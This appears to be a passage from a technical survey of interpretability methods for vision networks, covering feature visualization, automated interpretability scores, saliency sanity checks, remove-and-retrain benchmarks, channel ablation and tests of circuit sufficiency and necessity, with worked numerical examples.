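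A very simple case shows why we often can't. Take a picture with two pixels, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two possible units:

- Unit 1 computes 0.9x + 0.1y.
- Unit 2 computes 0.1x + 0.9y.

Suppose two channels each depend on two pixels, x and y, whose values range from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Both channels reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their visualizations are identical. But when x = 1 and y = 0, the first channel gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. The visualization includes both pixels but doesn't show which one matters more.

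If we always guess halfway between the minimum and the maximum, the error will be at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. They also prove that no rule can guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same results hold for several narrower kinds of function, including linear functions of more than one input, as in the example above.

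The theorem concerns the worst case, including units that training might never produce. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, people did much better than chance at predicting activations. The theorem also assumes that we know only the extremes, whereas researchers who study circuits can read the weights. It therefore rules out treating a visualization as proof of what a channel detects, but it doesn't show that visualizations are usually wrong.

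### How much other evidence helps

The circuits researchers recommended combining feature visualizations with dataset examples, and the curve study added drawn curves, hand-labelled photographs and an analysis of the weights. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining methods, using visualizations to suggest hypotheses and other evidence to confirm them.

This reply largely answers the human experiments for the curve detectors. The drawings tested those channels' responses directly, so the case for them doesn't depend on whether an untrained person can interpret an optimised image. Few other channels have had such tests. The labels in the dog-head circuit come from visualizations and dataset examples, and in the 2021 occlusion experiment, people who saw both kinds of image did no better than people who saw only one. Adding dataset examples is sensible, but it doesn't provide the kind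 of evidence that exists for curves.

Drawn stimuli help less with the worry about paths, because a drawing of a curve is also an unusual image, and the network might process it differently from a curve in a photograph. Photographs sampled at every level of activation are a better test because they show how the channel responds to ordinary inputs. The curve study used such photographs for mixed3b:379, and they broadly supported the label.

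Agreement between several kinds of evidence about a channel is reassuring only if nobody has deliberately altered the network to produce it. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack that changes the optimised images and the dataset examples together, and another that manipulates whole circuits. Someone auditing another company's network would therefore need to test its behaviour independently, while researchers who trained the network themselves have much less reason to worry.

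Extra evidence narrows down what a channel could be computing, but examples alone can never guarantee the answer. The weights are especially useful evidence. Reading them would settle the question in the two-pixel example, but they are harder to interpret in a deep network because the labels of the earlier channels may also be wrong.

### Making optimised images more like photographs

Newer methods try to remove the repetitive patterns and strange colours that make many visualizations hard to read. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which keeps the overall strength of fine and coarse detail fixed at the level of a typical picture and optimises only how that detail is arranged. The paper tested MACO on the occlusion task with 191 participants.

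*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of reference photographs, instead of maximising the target channel's activation. The references can be patches that strongly activate that channel. To compare the distributions, the method matches values by rank. If an earlier channel has activations of 3, 1 and 2 at three positions of the new image, and 10, 30 and 20 in the reference, the targets for those positions become 30, 10 and 20. The method then changes the image to reduce the squared differences between its activations and these targets. This discourages repetition, because an image filled with dogs' eyes would produce far more strong activations than the reference. However, the matching ignores where each value occurred in the reference, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that complex spatial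 arrangements are still difficult.

If birds often appear on grass, matching photographs could also add grass to the image for a beak detector, which is the kind of error optimisation was meant to prevent. VITAL therefore weights each activation by its relevance to the target, using layer-wise relevance propagation. The method is promising for readability, but its images depend on the choice of photographs and on the attribution method. A recognisable picture of a beak is useful only if the channel responds to beaks, so these images, like the older ones, need to be tested on how well they predict the channel's responses.

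*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticises hand-made constraints for adding outside biases, and image generators guided by text prompts because describing an image in words loses information. It proposes EnergyDPS to avoid both problems.

### Measuring interpretability automatically

Human experiments can cover only a small fraction of a network's channels. *Network Dissection* (2017) offered an early alternative. Its method compares where a channel activates in images with outlines people have drawn around objects, parts, textures and colours. If the activations overlap enough with outlined wheels, for example, the method labels the channel a wheel detector. It can find only concepts that people have already outlined, so it could easily have missed high-low frequency detectors.

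Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, instead automated the choice between two photographs. A program measures how much each test photograph resembles the images that activate a unit strongly and those that activate it weakly. Let s₊ be the average similarity to the strong set and s₋ the average similarity to the weak set. The program computes

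margin = (s₊ − s₋ for the strong test photograph) − (s₊ − s₋ for the weak one)

and converts the margin into a probability of answering correctly. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of this probability over 20 pairs of photographs. For example, similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 for the strong photograph and 0.4 and 0.6 for the weak one give a margin of 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6, which favours the right answer.

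The score correlated at 0.80 with people's results on individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. The researchers also used it to pick the untested units in InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50 that it predicted would be easiest and hardest, and 236 new participants found them easy and hard as predicted. When the researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, they found that more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units.

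A high score means that the photographs that activate a unit most strongly look alike and differ from those that activate it most weakly. The unit's label can still be wrong. If the strongest activations all come from photographs of dogs on grass, the unit could score well whether it detects dogs or grass.

The task that the program imitates is also flawed, because people can sometimes answer correctly just by ruling out the photograph that resembles the weakly activating references. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. People's scores should then have dropped to chance, 50%, but they were 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the 2023 comparison, people had scored 83% and 80% for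 these two networks. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer does better, with a gain of about 27 points compared with 23 for the ResNet-50.

This makes small differences between networks in the earlier studies hard to trust, but it casts less doubt on the finding that photographs are more useful than optimised images. In one version of Borowski and colleagues' experiment, people saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, and photographs still did better, at 73% compared with about 65% for optimised images.

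Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. People saw an optimised image, nine photographs and heat maps for a feature. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, and others described the feature in words. A click scored 50 if the feature's response at that spot was average and 100 if it was the strongest. The study used features from sparse autoencoders in the final layers of six vision transformers, and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

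| Model | Training | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled categories | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled categories | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

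The four models trained without category labels all did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. Models whose features responded in small, well-defined areas did better on both tasks. The study found no significant relation between interpretability and accuracy, but six models are too few to rule one out. The much larger automated comparison did find a relation.

Clicking tests a label better than agreement does, because several people can agree on the same wrong description. It still can't show which of two things in the same place, such as a dog's fur and its body, activates the channel. Since participants saw optimised images, photographs and heat maps together, the results don't show how much the optimised images contributed.

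People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 ranked last on both clicking and agreement. So a researcher's sense that a visualization makes a channel clear is poor evidence that the label is right.

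## Testing attributions and circuits by intervention

A channel can have the right label and still make no difference to what the network does. To test whether it matters, researchers intervene by changing part of the network or the picture, then compare the result with the explanation's prediction.

An attribution score predicts how much the output will change if a channel or a pixel changes, so a researcher can test it by making the change. A circuit needs two other tests, and it can easily pass one and fail the other. It is sufficient if the network behaves as before when a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when the researcher ablates the circuit itself.

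### One scale for sufficiency and necessity

Let m be a measure of the behaviour, such as the average logit for "cab" on photographs of cabs. Write m(full) for the intact network, m(none) for the network with every part ablated, and m(C) for the network with everything outside circuit C ablated. The circuit's normalised score is

score(C) = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

If the full network gives a logit of 10, the fully ablated network gives 2 and the circuit alone gives 8, the circuit's score is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.75. The same formula applies to the remainder, which is the network without the circuit. If the remainder gives 7, its score is (7 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.625. The circuit is then nearly sufficient but not necessary.

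*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula with mean ablation. It calls the circuit's score faithfulness and the remainder's score completeness, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of integrated gradients.)

If every part had a fixed effect of its own, the two scores would add up to 1. In the example they add up to 1.375, so the circuit and the remainder partly duplicate each other. An extreme case is min(1, a + b), where either floppy-ear channel alone scores 1, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. In the unit max(0, p + q − 1), by contrast, both inputs are necessary and neither is sufficient, because either one alone scores 0.

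A score can also exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out channels that inhibit the output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* caps such scores at 1. The cap stops an overshoot in one circuit from offsetting a shortfall in another, but it also counts the overshoot as a perfect result.

The way researchers average the score can change it greatly. Suppose ablating everything lowers the logit by 8 on one photograph and by 0.5 on another, and the circuit restores all of the first loss and none of the second. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* divides the average recovery by the average loss, which would give 4/4.25, or 0.94. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which tests models that take both pictures and text, averages the separate ratios, which would give 0.5. Both methods are valid, but the first gives more weight to photographs on which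 ablation has a larger effect.

A circuit's score also depends on the choice of m. Suppose the full network gives "cab" a logit of 10 and "minivan" 7. A circuit that gives them 10 and 12 preserves the cab logit perfectly but predicts the wrong category. Another circuit that gives them 3 and 1 predicts the right category, but scores only 1/8 on the cab logit if the fully ablated network's cab logit is 2. Żukowska and colleagues require the measure used to test a circuit to differ from the one used to prune it, so they prune by the effect on the logit and then test accuracy. This rule seems sensible, because a circuit can otherwise score well through quirks of the measure used to prune it.

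### Attribution maps after randomising the weights

An attribution that depends on what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on maps that score pixels. They replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random ones, starting at the logits and working down towards the input, and compared each method's map with the original along the way. In a separate test on smaller networks, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

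The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, produced almost the same map from a random network as from a trained one. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. A person could easily find such a map convincing, because people expect the evidence for a bird to be at its edges.

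When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of the bird stayed visible in the maps from integrated gradients and input times gradient, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. With signs included, however, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline can persist because both methods multiply a slope by the input, which doesn't change when the weights do.

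Activation times gradient on channels has the same form, so it probably has the same weakness. Suppose two channels have activations of 10 and 1 and gradients of 0.5 and 0.4, so their scores are 5 and 0.4. Randomising only the layers above leaves the activations unchanged. If the new gradients are −0.3 and 0.4, the scores become −3 and 0.4. The first channel still has a much larger absolute score, though it now counts against the category. A ranking by absolute score could therefore stay the same just because the activations did, so comparing signs is safer.

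The test is also less decisive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the pictures. It used tasks in which each picture contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks guided backpropagation passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different for a random network. Passing also doesn't show that a method is useful. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass, because its maps would change completely when the weights changed, but those maps would be useless.

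### Deleting pixels, with and without retraining

A deletion test removes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and measures how quickly the network's confidence in the category falls. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order. With a good attribution map, confidence should fall quickly in the first test and rise quickly in the second. However, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out that the output may change simply because the network was not trained on pictures with holes in them.

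Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact pictures to 0.5% on the damaged ones. Networks trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the pictures, since the remaining tenth of the pixels still held enough information for a fairly good classifier.

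The remove and retrain (ROAR) benchmark removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from both the training and the test pictures, then trains new networks. The more accuracy falls, the better the method. On photographs of objects, food and birds, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that take the mean square or the variance of gradients over noisy copies of the picture did far better than random.

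Hooker and colleagues justified retraining with an artificial problem in which they knew that only four of the 16 inputs contained information about the label. They removed the useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if those inputs had mattered. With retraining, it held until they had removed 75% of the inputs and began removing the useful ones.

Another possible reading of this result is that the original network used uninformative inputs to cancel noise, which all 16 inputs shared. In a simpler version with two inputs, the first is the signal plus noise and the second is the noise alone. A network can recover the signal by subtracting the second input from the first. The second input contains no information about the label, but setting it to zero damages this network's calculation. In the experiment, a retrained model could cancel the noise using only the four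 useful inputs, so the others stopped mattering. Retraining measures what information is in the data, while an attribution is supposed to describe one particular network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one the scores came from.

Blurry maps also score better on the benchmark. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, first compared two ways of removing pixels at random from pictures of 200 kinds of bird. A retrained network reached 71.0% accuracy after half the pixels were removed in scattered positions, but only 28.2% after a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither method uses any information about a network. The rectangle hides more because a scattered pixel's neighbours usually reveal what it looked like.

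They then blurred the maps of several attribution methods before running the benchmark. Blurring cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Even so, it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a different kind of smoothing did so in 74, though some of the differences were small. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already reported that smoothing its own method's maps brought them level with Grad-CAM's. A good score on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful.

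Researchers ran all of these tests on attribution maps over the input image, not on channel scores. The closest equivalents for channels compare scores with the measured effects of ablation, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did on InceptionV1 and Shah and colleagues did with random groups of components. These comparisons avoid the problem of retraining, but they still depend on what replaces the ablated channels.

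### Single channels and overall accuracy

The ablation evidence on single channels looked bad at first for anyone who hoped to understand a network one channel at a time. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether channels that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a channel's selectivity as

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

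A channel that averages 0.9 on waterfalls and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. One that responds equally to all classes scores 0.

Morcos and colleagues then set each channel to zero and measured how much the network's performance dropped. In a network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. They concluded that a network may not need individually selective channels to perform well. Feature visualizations and dataset examples often draw attention to these selective channels.

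They also found that ablation more easily damaged networks forced to memorise random labels than networks trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same pictures, the five that did best on new pictures were more robust to ablation than the five that did worst. Networks that do well on new pictures seem to distribute their computation across many channels, which makes it harder to find any single channel that matters.

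Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing one channel can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. They removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15.

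Each class makes up 1/365 of the test pictures, so losses of 23 and 15 points on two classes lower overall accuracy by only 38/365, or about 0.1 points. Some classes also improved slightly when Zhou and colleagues removed a channel, and *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) notes that such gains can leave overall accuracy unchanged.

For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that one channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, because chance alone would push one of them down by a few points. But chance doesn't explain why the affected classes resembled each other. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on waterfalls (by 50 points), fountains and hot springs. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing more selective channels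 caused larger drops on the worst-hit class. This fits the results of Morcos and colleagues, because a channel that matters a lot to a few classes can easily have a smaller average effect than one that matters a little to many.

These experiments show what a trained network uses, but not whether it had to learn selective channels, since another network might do equally well without them. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) tested this by adding a term to the training loss that raises or lowers selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* later found that selectivity matters for learning mainly in the first rounds of training.

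### Twenty channels for a ski resort

Single ablations miss channels that duplicate each other, so Zhou and colleagues also removed channels in groups. They chose the channels one at a time, picking those whose removal did the most damage to a given class. Removing five channels lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing randomly chosen channels made almost no difference.

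In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested channels for both necessity and sufficiency in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, also trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. The four channels that mattered most to "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four cut the network's accuracy at classifying scenes as ski resorts or not from 81.4% to 64.0%. The table shows the results for the top 20. Ski resorts and other scenes count equally in this task, so guessing gives 50%, which can stand in for the fully ablated network's accuracy in the normalised score.

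| Channels kept | Ski resort or not | Normalised score | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 1 | 53.3% |
| All except the top 20 | 53.5% | 0.11 | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 0.88 | 2.1% |

Within this layer, the 20 channels are nearly sufficient and almost entirely necessary for recognising ski resorts. Their score and that of the remaining channels add up to about 1, so the two groups hardly duplicate each other. The result was similar across classes. Removing a class's top 20 channels reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by just 3.6 points.

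This is some of the best evidence that small groups of channels matter. Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on training pictures and measured the effects on held-out ones, so the effects can't be due to picking channels that happened to suit the test pictures. A network also couldn't do well by labelling everything "ski resort", since that would have scored 50%. Tests on pictures of a single class, such as the black widow test, are weaker because they don't rule out this kind of blanket labelling.

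A group of 20 channels is only part of a circuit because it has no edges. The experiment doesn't show how earlier layers compute "snow". It left all of those layers intact, so the 20 channels are sufficient only in combination with them.

### Predictions that came true

An ablation can show that a channel matters without showing that its label is right. A stronger test is to use the label to predict something that nobody would otherwise expect. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) did this in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* by predicting InceptionV1's mistakes.

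An activation atlas is a map of what a layer represents. To make one, researchers ran a million photographs through the network and kept the list of activations at one random position in each. They arranged these lists on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, divided the plane into a grid, and averaged the lists in each cell. For each cell, they made a feature visualization and calculated an attribution to every class as activation times gradient.

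Carter and colleagues compared the cells that support "grey whale" with those that support "great white shark" and noticed that one of the shark cells looked partly like a baseball. They guessed that the network used the same detector for a baseball's red stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. To test this, they added a baseball to the corner of a picture of a grey whale, and the network classified the picture as a great white shark. When they made the baseball larger, the top answer became "baseball".

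Other pairs of classes showed similar effects. The network seemed to recognise a scuba diver's air tank using its detectors for steam locomotives, so adding something shiny, round and metallic to an image could change its classification from snorkeller to scuba diver. Adding noodles could change the classification from frying pan to wok, but less reliably. This fits the atlas, in which the noodle cells favoured "wok" only slightly.

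Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches, each on 1,000 pictures from the class it was meant to disrupt. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 in 5 pictures. With the best of the four corners and the most effective size, this rose to about 1 in 2. They compared each patch with one of random noise, to check that the patch wasn't just covering up evidence for the original class.

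The lower figure is more reliable, because trying several positions and sizes gives any patch more chances to succeed. The examples were hand-picked, the pictures came from the training set, and Carter and colleagues say that many comparisons between classes reveal no such patch. Patches designed by optimisation are also far more effective, but designing them takes no understanding of the network, whereas a person would have been unlikely to think of a baseball without the right idea about the shark detector. The experiment shows that baseball-like patterns can push the network towards "shark", but an ablation would be needed to show that the network needs the shared detector to recognise real sharks.

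Networks that generate pictures allow more direct edits. Bau and colleagues removed 20 channels labelled "tree" from a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree pixels disappeared, and the network drew the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating 20 "door" channels added a door in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not on a tree or in the sky. The main effects matched the labels, but the exceptions couldn't be predicted from them and suggest that later layers suppress doors that don't fit their surroundings.

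Game-playing networks suit this kind of test because their failures are easy to count. *Understanding RL Vision* studies a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must collect a coin while dodging buzzsaws and moving enemies. Every level is newly generated, so the network has to learn to recognise these objects instead of memorising a few routes. If a researcher has correctly identified the network's buzzsaw features, removing them should make the agent hit more buzzsaws but not more enemies. General damage to the network would make it hit more of both.

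### Damage that any ablation would cause

The problem that cut accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5% in the pixel experiment could also affect channel ablation. Later layers may fail because their input is unlike their inputs during training, regardless of how much information the ablation removed. Retraining can't solve this for circuits, because the retrained network might use a different circuit to do the same job.

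If removing a circuit does far more harm than removing the same number of random parts, general disruption is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits in language models with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit outperformed all 100 of its random sets. This check is necessary but easy to pass. If most edges do almost nothing, even a poor circuit will outperform random ones. The random parts should also be about as active as the circuit's parts, as the comparison by Kwon and colleagues showed.

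The choice of replacement value can also change the result. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a channel at its average did more damage than setting it to zero, although Ghorbani and Zou later preferred averages. Similarly, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that in early experiments on language models, good scores were much easier to get with activation patching than with mean ablation, but the circuits found with patching were less complete and "qualitatively unsatisfying".

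A likely reason is that patching preserves whatever the two inputs have in common. Suppose someone replaces the activations outside a circuit with those from a copy of a zebra photograph in which the zebra is painted out. The copy still shows the savannah. If dry grass raises the zebra logit, that effect remains in the ablated network, so the circuit can omit the grass channels with no loss in performance. Mean ablation would remove the effect of the grass too, so a sufficient circuit would have to include those channels. Żukowska and colleagues use painted-out copies, so their small circuits explain how a vision transformer distinguishes a zebra from the same scene without one, but other features may also contribute to the answer "zebra".

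Even mean ablation is a lenient test. Causal scrubbing is a stricter one that replaces activations with those from any other input the explanation treats as equivalent. The circuits in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* are not fully faithful by that standard.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy causes a more serious problem than low scores because it allows many different circuits to work equally well. Suppose that a network contains ten pairs of duplicate channels and needs one channel from each pair. A circuit can use either member of each pair, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 smallest circuits. Each has a normalised score of 1, and so do the channels it leaves out, which form another of the 1,024 circuits. Two researchers could therefore publish circuits that have no channels in common, and both circuits would pass every test of sufficiency.

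Real networks are less extreme, but similar redundancy may explain why the circuits that Żukowska and colleagues extracted for the same class only partly overlapped. If a model has several routes, more data won't identify a single correct circuit, because there isn't one. Random baselines can't single one out either, since all the alternatives would beat them.

Testing necessity helps more, because if the remainder scores well, the researcher knows that another route exists and can look for it by running the same search on the remainder. In the example, this second search would find the duplicates, and ablating both members of any pair would stop the behaviour. The best description of such a network is therefore a list of the ten pairs.

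A behaviour can also depend on many parts of a network but fail when only a few are disrupted. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) found this for the distinction between living and non-living things in four language models. The sufficient circuits were often large, but replacing only the 20 highest-ranked edges with their values from a contrasting input brought the normalised score below 0.1 in every model. A chain of steps could produce this result, because breaking one link stops the chain, but keeping only that link isn't enough to produce the behaviour. A short list of necessary edges, though easy to read, may therefore leave out most of the computation.

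### Recent vision circuits and planted answers

Studies of automatic circuit extraction in vision networks have used different tests. Kwon and colleagues removed their circuits and measured the resulting loss, which tests necessity. Żukowska and colleagues, like Andrade and Konkle, kept only the circuit, which tests sufficiency. A circuit from one of these studies could therefore fail the other test without contradicting the published results. Putting Kwon and colleagues' results on the normalised scale would also require the average logit with every part ablated. In ResNet50, for example, removing the circuits lowered the average logit from 17.17 to 6.41. The normalised score would be 0.37 if the fully ablated logit were 0, but only 0.12 if it were 5.

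*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures both the sufficiency and necessity of its circuits and compares them with random ones. It argues that both measures depend only on the network's final output, so a circuit could score well on them without reflecting the computation inside. For circuits made of sparse features, it therefore adds a third measure aimed at that internal computation. This is a good idea because a circuit diagram describes how each part affects the next, as well as which parts produce the right answer. A researcher can test those effects by changing one feature and watching the features it is supposed to affect.

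The surest way to check a method is to test it on a network whose circuit is already known. The problem with 16 inputs provides such a test for input attributions, and it also shows how easily a designer can misjudge which inputs a trained model will use. Shah and colleagues planted the blue-square shortcut in a network, but training still determined which filters would detect the square. A person chose every weight in the hand-written curve detectors, so an extraction method that works should recover the designed circuit. Someone could then add a second copy of the circuit and see whether the method finds one copy, both, or an arbitrary mixture.
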